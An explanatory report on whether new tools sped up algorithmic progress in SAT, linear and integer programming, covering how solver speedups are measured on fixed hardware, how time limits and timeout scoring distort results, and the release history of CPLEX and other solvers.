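# Did new tools speed up algorithmic progress in SAT solving, integer programming and other computing fields?

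## What counts as a tool, a speedup and a break

Computing is a good place to test whether a field's measured progress jumps when its researchers get a much better tool, because several computing fields have decades of records of how fast their programs ran. Running an old program and a new one on the same computer removes the effect of faster hardware, and the speedup that remains is algorithmic progress. A tooling shift is the arrival of something researchers work with, such as a compiler (the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor), a shared library of ready-made routines, a benchmark, a testing system or a coding assistant. A break is a visible departure of the field's progress from its earlier trend after a tooling shift.

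Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered data on game playing, the factoring of large numbers and four other areas to learn how progress might go once AI systems did the research themselves. By 2026 the question had become practical, since AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies that develop them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

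Even a firm figure for how much a tool speeds up researchers would not show how much it speeds up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Suppose a lab's models improve twice as fast as they used to. Part of that improvement comes from ever larger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so the part that comes from better algorithms must have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour gets a boost, that boost must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. A tool that made every researcher ten times faster might therefore only double the speed of the field. Jones (2026),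 in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues more generally that the effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how well it performs them, and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are.

Machine learning's record is too short to check this arithmetic. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found a sharp bend in early 2026 in a series of just 13 OpenAI models, and the causes of such bends are open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may come from a new training method that OpenAI adopted a year earlier, and that coding agents may have had little to do with it. Older fields have longer records and many tooling shifts, so they can provide a base rate, meaning how often something happened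 across comparable past cases.

### Three problems and the programs that solve them

Much of the best evidence comes from three kinds of problem. The first is SAT, short for satisfiability: deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Here is a formula with three clauses, all of which have to hold:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

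If A is true, the second clause forces C to be true and the third forces B to be false. The first clause also holds, so the answer is yes. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 300 variables have about 10^90, too many for a program to try one at a time.

Linear programming (LP) means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints, where "linear" means that quantities are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. Suppose a workshop has 24 hours and 6 boards to make tables and benches. A table takes 6 hours and 1 board and earns 50 euros, and a bench takes 4 hours and 2 boards and earns 40 euros. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which uses all the hours and boards and earns 210 euros.

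Customers won't buy half a bench, so this problem calls for mixed-integer programming (MIP), which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Rounding up to 2 benches breaks both limits, and rounding down to 1 bench earns 190 euros. The best whole-number plan is 4 tables and no benches, which earns 200 euros.

A MIP solver typically solves a problem like this by splitting it into cases. It first ignores the whole-number rule and finds the 210-euro plan. It then considers plans with at least two benches separately from plans with at most one. With two or more benches, the best plan is 2 tables and 2 benches, for 180 euros. With at most one, it is 3⅓ tables and 1 bench, for about 207 euros, so the solver splits that case again. Plans with up to three tables earn at most 190 euros, and those with four or more earn 200. No case is left that could beat 200. Real problems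 need a lot more splitting. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports one test problem on which solvers from around 2001 went through 467,454 cases and their modern successors 192,719.

A solver is a program that takes any problem of a given type and searches for an exact answer. "Exact" means that a SAT solver either finds a working assignment or reports that none exists, and that a MIP solver proves that its plan is the best one. An instance is one concrete problem given to a solver, such as the workshop's.

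This setup lets researchers track solver speed over decades. An instance is a file whose right answer never changes, so they can run programs written twenty years apart on the same file and the same computer. According to Grace, the SAT community has held a competition every year or two since 2002 and published the results in detail; the 2007 edition alone produced 78,507 timings on fixed hardware. For LP and MIP, Koch and colleagues tracked down copies of old solvers and found that two decades of work on the software had made solving about nine times faster for LP and fifty times faster for MIP. Few other fields could run such a test. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that peers judge most scientific work qualitatively, and that single-number records mostly exist where answers are easy to check.

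Developers compare solvers on a benchmark set, a fixed, shared collection of instances. The time limit is the running time after which testers stop a solver and count the instance as unsolved. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical solver that uses the fastest available program for each instance. If one program takes 10 seconds on the first instance and 1,000 on the second, and another takes 1,000 and 10, the virtual best solver needs 10 seconds for each. Real solvers do differ this much. Koch and colleagues recall that when researchers put together a MIP benchmark set in 2010, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average running time, but on single instances the fastest was up to 1,000 times as fast as the slowest.

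### Machines, tools and algorithms

A program can get faster because of a faster machine, better tools for its developers or a better algorithm, and a single speedup often involves all three. Modern processors, for example, can multiply and add in a single instruction. An old program does not benefit until someone recompiles it with a compiler that supports the instruction or links it to a library that uses it. Extra processor cores help even less by themselves, because someone has to redesign the algorithm to divide the work among them. Koch and colleagues discuss these cases and conclude that hardware and algorithmic progress are hard to separate.

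Running the older and newer programs on the same machine removes most of the effect of hardware, but not the effect of tools. The newer program was usually built with a newer compiler and calls newer libraries, so a same-machine comparison counts some gains that came directly from tools as algorithmic progress.

A tool can also help without speeding up a solver's machine code, and this is probably the more interesting case for anyone thinking about AI. A benchmark set, for example, lets a developer find out in an afternoon whether an idea works, and so try more ideas in a year. Coding assistants help in much the same way, though they can also write faster code directly.

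Tools can also be hard to separate from algorithms, and open-source solvers are the clearest example. Suppose a university group publishes the source code of a SAT solver that runs twice as fast as its rivals because of a new rule for choosing which variable to try next. The rule is an algorithm, but other groups that download the code, change forty lines and enter the result in the next competition are using the solver as a tool, just as they use a compiler.

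Most such cases can be settled by treating what researchers work with as a tool and the method they produce as an algorithm. The first group's twofold gain is then algorithmic progress. The release of the code is a tooling shift, and its effect shows in how everyone's progress changes afterwards. The same program can therefore count as both an algorithm and a tool, as long as the tool isn't credited with the gain that the new algorithm brought when it first appeared.

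### Steps and changes of slope

A break can be a step or a change of slope. A step is a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its earlier rate. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the yearly rate of progress. The invented numbers below give the speed of a field's best program relative to year 0. Speed normally grows by a factor of 1.2 each year. In the step column, speed triples in year 3 and then returns to its usual growth. In the last column, speed grows by a factor of 1.5 each year from year 3 on.

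| Year | No break | Step in year 3 | Change of slope from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 4.32 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 5.18 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 6.22 | 4.86 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 7.46 | 7.29 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 15.48 | 36.91 |

The two broken series are almost equal in year 6, so you could not tell from measurements in years 2 and 6 alone which kind of break had occurred. By year 10 they differ by more than a factor of two.

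The natural way to measure a step is by how many years of the field's usual progress it makes at once. This is the logarithm of the step's size divided by the logarithm of the usual yearly progress.

years of progress at once = ln(step factor) / ln(usual yearly factor)

For the step in the table this is ln 3 / ln 1.2 = 1.10 / 0.18, or about 6. One of those six years of progress would have happened anyway, so the field ends up five years ahead of its old trend. The no-break series would reach 4.32 in year 8. The formula uses logarithms because speedups multiply. Six years at 1.2 give a factor of about 3, whereas adding 0.2 six times would give only 2.2. The result also depends heavily on the field's usual rate. In a field that doubles its speed every year, the same threefold jump equals only 1.6 years of progress.

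The approach follows AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a project on abrupt change in the history of technology. In its worked example, a quantity stands at 600 and grows by 2 a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed years matters for solvers too, because a field that usually gains a factor of 1.2 a year, publishes nothing for five years and then releases a program 2.5 times faster has only caught up with its trend. AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. These thresholds are demanding for software, because ten years of progress is a factor of about 6 in a field that gains a factor of 1.2 a year and about 1,000 in one that doubles yearly.

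For a change of slope, the corresponding number is the logarithm of the new yearly rate divided by the logarithm of the old one. In the table it is ln 1.5 / ln 1.2, about 2.2, so the field now moves 2.2 times as fast as before. This ratio can be compared with METR's doubling at Anthropic, but years of progress gained at once cannot be converted into it.

A compiler that produces faster code speeds up each program once, so it should cause a step. A tool that lets researchers try more ideas may change the slope, but only for a while. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, researchers need an ever larger boost to hold the faster pace, so a fixed boost would raise the slope and then let it fall back. A step can also look like a change of slope while a tool is being adopted. If the extra factor of 2.5 in the table's step is spread over five years, the field improves by a factor of 1.44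 a year instead of 1.2 until the fifth year is over.

It takes more data to tell whether a surprising point is a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The convention at AI Impacts was to keep the old trend after one surprising point and start a new, faster one only after two in a row. The choice of scale can also create or hide a break because, as Grace notes, progress can slow down by one measure while speeding up by another. When a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its playing strength on the usual rating scale rises roughly in a straight line. For running times, the logarithm of speed is the sensible scale, since a constant yearly factor then gives a straight line and a break shows up as a jump or a bend.

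Fixing the date of the tooling shift before looking at the record also helps, because a noisy series will usually have a bend somewhere. METR did this for language models, choosing January 2026 as the date from which their effect on public discoveries might become visible. Reported software vulnerabilities rose steeply after that date, but seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the speed of a commercial MIP solver and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on a fixed machine, showed no clear change of slope by August. The MIP solver's record is weak evidence, because its maker publishes one release a year and the latest figure was from 2025.

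## Measuring algorithmic speedup apart from faster machines

Comparing old and new programs on the same machine takes five steps: finding old programs that still run, running them alongside new ones, choosing the instances, setting a time limit, and combining the results into one number. Each step involves choices, and in one well-documented case the time limit and the scoring rule together change the measured speedup by a factor of more than 200.

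### Getting old and new programs onto one machine

Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, list four ways to compare a new method with an old one. A researcher can reuse the published results, run the old code on an old computer, recompile it for a new one, or rewrite the old method from scratch. Published running times come from slower computers and usually cover too few instances. Old computers are hard to find, and the software they need is often harder to find. Rewriting the old method takes a lot of time and earns no scientific credit, and any poor results may be the fault of the rewrite. Studies of progress therefore mostly try to get the old code working on a new machine.

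Running twenty-year-old solvers on modern computers is only just possible. Koch and colleagues got old copies from the companies that own the solvers for their 2022 study of LP and MIP, and some failed to run on one of their newer computers. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) had to edit the source code of old SAT solvers before a modern compiler would accept it. They built 32-bit versions because the 64-bit ones often crashed or solved fewer instances.

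Whether a researcher recompiles old solvers affects what the comparison measures. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) describes a test of CPLEX, a commercial solver that he co-founded a company to sell. He recompiled every old version for his test machine, so all versions got roughly the same help from the compiler. Koch and colleagues ran the old solvers as their makers had shipped them, so their estimate of algorithmic speedup includes any gains from newer compilers. They think these gains were small, because a routine that had not changed between two versions of CPLEX ran equally fast in both.

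To measure the effect of hardware, they ran one old program on two computers, an 870 MHz Pentium III from around 2001 and a 3.6 GHz Intel i7. On 33 linear programs the newer computer was 21 times as fast on average, with speedups from 16 to nearly 47 times. On 16 network-flow problems it was 20 times as fast on average, and they adopted that figure.

Even a single computer's speed varies. The i7 can raise its clock to 4.7 GHz when only one core is busy, and in one experiment a program ran at half speed when the other seven cores were also busy. Koch and colleagues warn that timings often vary by 25% or more. They also let the new MIP solvers use up to eight cores, while the old ones could use only one. Some of the gain they credit to algorithms therefore required both new code and modern hardware.

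Many public benchmarks do not hold the machine fixed. *Expanding the Focus* (2026), from the optimisation software company GAMS, presents a current MIP benchmark and keeps the tables from earlier rounds so that readers can follow progress. Solver versions and hardware both change between rounds, so readers cannot tell from the tables how much of a speedup came from each.

### Choosing instances and setting a time limit

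For LP, Koch and colleagues used 60 instances, mostly from public benchmarks. For MIP, they used 339 from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public library of MIP instances. They dropped instances that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one second, because their timings were only precise to a second. They also dropped MIP instances that no new solver finished in six hours, since an old solver would have been unlikely to solve them.

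Excluding more instances as "too easy" under such rules increases the measured speedup, because easy instances have little room to get faster. Hard instances are already overrepresented in libraries, as people rarely submit a problem that a solver finished on the first try. But people also formulate their problems so that current solvers can handle them, so libraries contain too few of the problems that nobody can yet solve.

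The time limit matters even more. If an old solver is still running when the limit expires, the tester knows only that it needs at least that long, so a short limit understates the speedup. A longer limit helps, but it takes more computing time, and each extra hour adds fewer solved instances. Koch and colleagues began with two hours and eventually extended the limit to a day.

### Combining the ratios

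The usual way to combine speedups is the geometric mean. To get it, one multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root.

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a new solver is ten times as fast as an old one on one instance and a tenth as fast on another. The arithmetic mean of 10 and 0.1 is about 5, so the new solver looks five times as fast. Inverting the ratios makes the old solver look five times as fast. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, and it gives less weight to a single extreme ratio.

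Researchers often use a shifted version, which adds a constant such as one second to every running time before averaging and subtracts it afterward. Without the shift, an improvement from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds would count as much as one from ten hours to one hour.

Comparing solvers requires a rule for timeouts. One option is to leave out every instance that either solver failed to finish. Another is to count a timeout as a finish exactly at the limit. The penalised scores PAR10 and PAR100 count it as ten times and a hundred times the limit, respectively. Here is an invented example with four instances.

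| Instance | Old solver | New solver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 s | 10 s |
| B | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| C | unsolved after 24 hours | 60 s |
| D | unsolved after 24 hours | 600 s |

The measured speedup between the same two solvers depends on the time limit and how timeouts are counted. On the two instances that both solvers finish, the speedup is 10. With a one-hour limit and timeouts counted at the limit, the ratios on the four instances are 10, 10, 60 and 6, and their geometric mean is about 14. Under PAR10, which counts each timeout as ten times the limit, the mean is 44. With a 24-hour limit, the mean is 67, or 213 under PAR10.

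### Twenty years of LP and MIP solvers

Koch and colleagues compared two virtual best solvers, each built by taking the best result on each instance from a group of solvers run with default settings. The old group was CPLEX 7 (2000), Xpress 14 (2002) and, for LP only, MOSEK 3 (2003). The new group was the 2019 and 2020 versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, plus MOSEK and COPT for LP. The comparison measures progress for a user with access to every solver, rather than the progress of any one product.

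Both virtual solvers finished 56 of the 60 LP instances within 24 hours, and on these the new one was about nine times as fast. Both solved only 105 of the 339 MIP instances, and on these the new one was about 50 times as fast. Over 20 years, these speedups average about 12% a year for LP and 22% for MIP, compared with 16% for hardware. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives total speedups of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MIP.

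The average speedup of 50 leaves out most of what changed in MIP. Of the 240 instances in the main MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on the modern computer. The new virtual best solver solved 123 of those in under ten minutes each, and its geometric mean time on all 149 was 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a factor of about 830, but Koch and colleagues do not call that a speedup, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. They report the number of newly solvable instances separately from the factor of 50.

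They also calculated what they would have found on MIPLIB 2017 if they had merged the two. The table gives their 20-year factors as yearly rates.

| Time limit | How a timeout counts | Speedup factor | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | left out (only instances both solved) | 50 | 22% |
| 1 hour | as 1 hour | 37 | 20% |
| 1 hour | as 10 hours (PAR10) | 226 | 31% |
| 1 hour | as 100 hours (PAR100) | 1,374 | 44% |
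| 24 hours | as 24 hours | 335 | 34% |
| 24 hours | as 10 days (PAR10) | 1,647 | 45% |
| 24 hours | as 100 days (PAR100) | 8,125 | 57% |

Every tenfold rise in the penalty multiplies the result by about six at the one-hour limit and by about five at the 24-hour limit. The effect is this large because a tenfold rise multiplies the geometric mean by ten raised to the share of instances the penalty affects, and most of the old runs timed out. PAR10 is still a reasonable way to rank solvers in a competition, where solving more instances should count for a lot. But its ratios are not speedups, and a series that switches from one scoring rule to another would show a break that no change in the field had caused.

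The 22% annual rate is probably the safest of these for comparing fields, because it is based on measured times. It is likely lower than what users gained, because it excludes the instances where the solvers improved most.

### Two figures for the same solver, 67.9 and 29,000

Estimates of CPLEX's speedup disagree much more sharply. Andrea Lodi compared version 1.2, from 1991, with version 11.0, from 2007, and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 MIP models, as Koch and colleagues report. Bixby compared the same versions and found a speedup of more than 29,000. Both used large collections of models and a time limit of 30,000 seconds. Over 16 years, Lodi's figure works out to 30% a year and Bixby's to 90%.

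Lodi compared the oldest and newest versions directly, so the time limit strongly affects the measured speedup. Suppose version 1.2 would need a year for a model that version 11.0 solves in 100 seconds. The true speedup is about 315,000, but the old run stops at 30,000 seconds, so the measured speedup is only 300. This must have happened often, because on a set of 1,852 models, version 1.2 solved only 15.0% within the limit, while version 11.0 solved 67.1% on the same hardware. When neither version solves a model, both times equal the limit and the model counts as no speedup. Version 11.0 solved only about 1,240 of the 1,852, so unless Lodi's 1,734 models were a very different collection, they included several hundred that neither version solved.

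Bixby ran 1,892 models through all twelve versions of CPLEX from 1.2 to 11 and compared each version only with the one before it. For each pair, he kept the models that at least one version solved, counted a timeout as 30,000 seconds, and took the geometric mean of the ratios of solving times. Multiplying the eleven means together gave the 29,000-fold speedup.

The chain gives a different answer from the direct comparison because some models drop out. If every link used the same models, the intermediate times would cancel out and the two answers would match, so short links that rarely hit the time limit don't fully explain the difference. In this invented example, the time limit is 10,000 seconds.

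| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 s |
| Hard | timeout | timeout | 1,000 s |

Compared directly, version 3 is 100 times as fast as version 1 on the easy model and at least 10 times as fast on the hard one, for a geometric mean of 32. In the chain, the step from version 1 to version 2 gives a factor of 10, based only on the easy model because neither version solves the hard one. The step from version 2 to version 3 gives 10 on both models, so multiplying the two steps gives 100. Counting the hard model as a tie in the first step would lower that step's factor to 3.2 and the chain's result to 32, matching the direct comparison.

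Which answer is closer to the truth depends on how long version 1 would have needed for the hard model, which nobody measured. If it would have needed 100,000 seconds, 100 is exactly right. If it would have needed barely over 10,000, the direct figure of 32 is right. If it would have needed ten million, the true mean is 1,000 and both figures are too low.

Leaving out ties seems to have a large enough effect to explain the whole gap between Lodi and Bixby. It divides the logarithm of each step's speedup by the share of models counted in that step. The logarithm of 67.9 is 41% of the logarithm of 29,000, so to explain the whole gap, the typical step would have to count about 41% of the models. CPLEX went from solving 15% of the models to solving 67%, and the midpoint is 41%. The close match is partly luck, since the two collections of models differ and the share may not have risen evenly.

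Chaining gets round the limit by assuming that models that couldn't be solved within it sped up as much as those that could. They may well have sped up more. An earlier study by Bixby and colleagues, which Koch and colleagues summarise, compared CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0 and found a mean speedup of 12 times on 758 models, but 528 times on those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Chaining also compounds errors. If the speedup for each of the eleven steps were 10% too high, the product would be too high by a factor of almost three. Bixby's test did not measure a 29,000-fold speedup on any fixed set of models, which is why he calls the figure "projected".

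Lodi's 67.9 is best read as a lower bound on the speedup on a fixed collection of problems, and Bixby's 29,000 as an estimate of how fast CPLEX improved on the problems it could handle at each date. Bixby's series is more useful for finding breaks because it gives a separate figure for every release. But a jump should be compared with the yearly rate from the same series. A tenfold jump equals 3.6 years of progress at Bixby's rate of 90% a year and 8.7 years at Lodi's 30%, so using Lodi's rate for a jump in Bixby's series would make it look more than twice as big.

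### Old solvers on a new computer against new solvers on an old one

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran a different kind of test, a challenge between two teams of SAT solvers. Team HW consisted of three old solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor. Team SW consisted of three newer solvers, Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances, and the score was the number of instances solved.

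They also ran both groups on both computers, along with several other solvers. The table puts the results in order of the solvers' age.

| Solver | Year | Team | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | HW | 73 | 76 |
| Satz | 1998 | | 7 | 9 |
| SATO | 2000 | | 15 | 19 |
| zChaff | 2001 | HW | 48 | 71 |
| siege v1 | 2003 | | 33 | 81 |
| siege v3 | 2003 | HW | 37 | 93 |
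| siege v4 | 2004 | | 45 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2011 | | 83 | 177 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose | 2016 | SW | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | SW | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | SW | 77 | 195 |
| Lingeling | 2019 | | 70 | 179 |
| Virtual best of the three old solvers | | HW | 87 | 124 |
| Virtual best of the three newer solvers | | SW | 124 | 198 |

The newer solvers solved 94 instances on average on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new computer. The two groups' virtual best solvers tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, which is a fair reading for solvers from about 2000 and 2019 on this set of instances.

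Despite the tie, each side can't be credited with half of the progress, because a third of the gain appears only when new solvers run on new hardware. The old solvers on the old computer solved 87 instances. Either change alone adds 37, while both together add 111. The newer solvers seem to need newer hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for SAT solvers, yet on the 1999 computer it solved fewer instances than MiniSat from 2008. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern processors. Grasp, at the other extreme, solved only three more instances on hardware twenty years newer. The newer solvers' lead therefore depends on the machine used for the comparison, and is 37 instances on the old computer and 74 on the new one.

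The test also included a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. On the 2019 computer, his version of the backtracking search that dominated in the early 1990s solved 4 instances. His version of its successor, which learns a new clause from every dead end, solved 98. This is good evidence that the change of algorithm mattered, apart from more careful programming.

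Counts of solved instances cannot be converted into a speedup or a yearly rate. Fichte and colleagues chose a benchmark set that old solvers could partly handle, and they warn that the result may not carry over to other sets. They left out multicore solvers because the old computer lacked multiple cores. They tested hardware from only two dates because they had to physically collect and set up the old computers.

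### How a measurement creates or hides a break

In the table of SAT solvers, progress appears to slow abruptly after 2008. On the 2019 computer, the number of instances solved rises from 93 for a 2004 solver to 178 for a 2008 solver, then by only 17 over the next eleven years. Part of this slowdown is an artefact, because the set has only 200 instances and a solver that finishes 178 has little left to gain. The set's designers also picked the instances by their difficulty in competitions held in 2009 and 2012, so solvers from around that time were bound to do reasonably well. A harder set could move the apparent slowdown to a later date.

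Choosing instances after seeing some of the results can distort a comparison even more. In *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, Lodi and Tramontani (2013) compared CPLEX 12.5 with and without one useful feature on more than 3,000 models. Among models that took at least one of the versions 1,000 seconds or more, removing the feature made the solver 23% slower. When they instead picked the hard models using only the normal version's times, the solver seemed 18% faster without the feature.

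The cause is luck, because tiny changes, such as the order of the variables in the file, can send a MIP solver down a completely different path. Some of the models that took the normal version longest were unlucky runs that almost any change would have improved. Lodi and Tramontani also describe an experiment by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci, who took 38 instances that were hard for CPLEX and added a constraint that has no effect on the answer. The solver got faster in eight out of nine trials, by as much as 25%.

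The same bias inflates any speedup on "problems that used to be hard" if the old solver alone determines which problems count as hard. The factor of 528 above was measured this way, though it is far too large for luck to explain most of it. Researchers can avoid the bias by counting an instance as hard if it was hard for any solver in the comparison, or by choosing the instances before running any solver.

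Chance variation can also hide small breaks. When Lodi and Tramontani ran the same version of CPLEX twice with different random seeds, the times on the 236 hardest models differed by 8%. A 5% speedup from a compiler or library would be undetectable in that test. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch estimate that detecting small changes takes at least several hundred instances, and many older papers used far fewer.

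A subtler problem is that developers know the public benchmark sets and tune their solvers to do well on them. Koch and colleagues say that this has happened a great deal with MIPLIB 2010 and 2017, and that it may lead them to overestimate progress. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically picks settings for CPLEX 12.9. With its help, and with no change to the underlying program, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, more than any other solver in the test. SAT researchers had likewise long tuned their solvers on the instances that Fichte and colleagues used. A jump in scores after a new benchmark set appears may therefore come from tuning to that set, and only running the same solver versions on unfamiliar instances can show whether it does.

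Old software is also sometimes lost or unusable. Fichte and colleagues could not include BerkMin, one of the successful SAT solvers of the early 2000s, because the surviving copy needs system libraries that modern versions of Linux no longer provide. The source code of siege appears to be lost, though working copies survive. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch tried to repeat published results for SIP, an academic MIP solver from the late 1990s. They had its source code and a suitable old computer, but SIP relies on a library from CPLEX 5.0, whose licences had expired. IBM, which now owns CPLEX, would not release the library because of the legal work involved.

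Missing programs make some gains appear later than they happened. If the best solver of 2002 no longer runs, the virtual best solver of 2002 looks slower than it was, and the next surviving solver gets credit for the missing one's gains. Commercial pressure can cause the same bias by keeping solvers out of comparisons. Mittelmann recalls in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* that the maker of Xpress asked him to leave it out after he published a comparison of CPLEX and Xpress in 2007.

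The most common obstacle is too few measurements over time. Koch and colleagues measured MIP solvers at two points, around 2001 and around 2020. Steady improvement of 22% a year would produce their factor of 50, but so would a single fifty-fold jump in 2008 with no progress before or after. Their data therefore cannot show whether a tool introduced in between made any difference. Bixby's comparison of twelve CPLEX versions gives eleven speedup ratios, each tied to a particular release, which is enough to look for a change in the rate of progress.

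## Linear and integer programming, release by release

A reader can compare Bixby's speedup ratios for CPLEX with the tools that solver developers gained over the same years. To judge whether a tool caused a jump, it helps to know how the solvers work and which part of their work became faster.

### How the solvers find an answer

Each plan for the workshop can be drawn as a point on a graph, with tables on one axis and benches on the other. The limits on hours and boards enclose a region with four corners: making nothing (0 euros), 4 tables (200 euros), 3 tables and 1.5 benches (210 euros), and 3 benches (120 euros). One of the corners is always a best plan, so a solver can ignore the other points. The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges for as long as the objective improves. From making nothing it goes to 4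 tables, then to 3 tables and 1.5 benches, where it stops because the next corner earns only 120 euros. With a million variables, each corner has a huge number of neighbours. Developers call the choice of the next edge pricing, and a good rule for it can avoid most of the steps.

The dual simplex method starts outside the region, at a point that earns at least as much as the best plan but breaks some limits, and moves until it reaches a point that breaks none. MIP solvers rely on it because they keep adding limits to problems they have already solved. When the workshop's solver tries plans with at most one bench, its old answer of 1.5 benches breaks the new limit. One dual simplex move takes the solver to 3⅓ tables and 1 bench.

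The barrier method goes through the middle of the region. With t tables and b benches, it maximises

50t + 40b + μ × [ln(24 − 6t − 4b) + ln(6 − t − 2b) + ln t + ln b]

The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a plan nears any limit, which keeps the solver away from the edges. The solver lowers the weight μ in steps, and the best point moves towards the best corner. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but there are few steps. Bixby (2022) reports in *Linear Programming* that in a 1989 test on an American Airlines crew-scheduling problem, a barrier code needed 9 steps for a version with 1,688 variables and 31 for one with 45,083. Several processors can share the work of each step. However, MIP solvers need an exact corner, so the method usually ends with a "crossover" to one, a simplex calculation that nobody has had much success splitting among processors.

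The case splitting in the workshop example is called branch-and-bound. Every case is a linear program, so a faster LP code speeds up the whole search. Cutting planes, or cuts, reduce the number of cases. Each cut is an extra limit that rules out some fractional plans but no whole-number plan. In the workshop, halving the hours limit 6t + 4b ≤ 24 gives 3t + 2b ≤ 12. Adding the boards limit t + 2b ≤ 6 gives 4t + 4b ≤ 18, or t + b ≤ 4.5. Since t + b must be a whole number, t + b ≤ 4. With this extra limit, the best corner is 4 tables and no benches, which is the right answer, so the solver doesn't need to split any cases.

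Solvers also simplify a problem before they start, a stage called presolve, which can determine whether they finish. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables. After 1.4 days and 32 million cases, the solver had improved neither its best plan nor its bound on how good a plan could be. The cause was a constraint like 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative. Splitting on x and then on y goes on forever, but dividing by two and rounding down the right-hand side gives x + y ≤ 0.

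### Linear programming since 1988

In the mid-1980s, most of the field thought LP software had little room left to improve. The leading simplex codes ran on mainframes and were mostly written in assembler tuned to one type of machine. Bixby writes that their basic form had hardly changed since the early 1970s. In a 1986 comparison, LINDO, the best of several LP programs for the new IBM PC, solved 14 of 16 test problems and was on average 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe code MPSX/370. The mainframe was roughly 15 times faster than the PC, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11.

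From 1988, when CPLEX 1.0 came out, to 2004, better algorithms made LP solvers about 3,300 times faster, an average gain of 66% a year. Faster hardware added another factor of 1,600. The 3,300 figure is based on comparing the primal (ordinary) simplex method of 1988 with whichever of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier was fastest on each problem in 2004, so some of the gain comes from having three methods to choose from.

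CPLEX's primal simplex method alone also became 43,500 times faster on at least one model, a production plan with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby ran it on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, where CPLEX 1.0 took 29.8 days, CPLEX 5.0 from 1997 took 1.5 hours and CPLEX 9.0 from 2003 took 59 seconds. The model was chosen for a slide presentation, so it is unlikely to be typical.

Some of the gains began with a United Airlines fleet-planning model from the late 1980s. It had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, and people in the field called it unsolvable. CPLEX 1.0 ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a plan that met the constraints. OB1, a barrier code, solved the model in 1,200 seconds, and John Gregory of Cray advised Bixby to give up on simplex. Bixby instead tried the dual simplex method, and then added steepest-edge pricing. In CPLEX 3.0, on one Hewlett-Packard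 workstation, the model took 27,765 seconds with primal simplex, 1,400 with barrier, 2,440 with dual simplex and Dantzig's original pricing rule, and 273 with dual simplex and steepest-edge pricing. Dual simplex with steepest-edge pricing is now the usual choice for LP.

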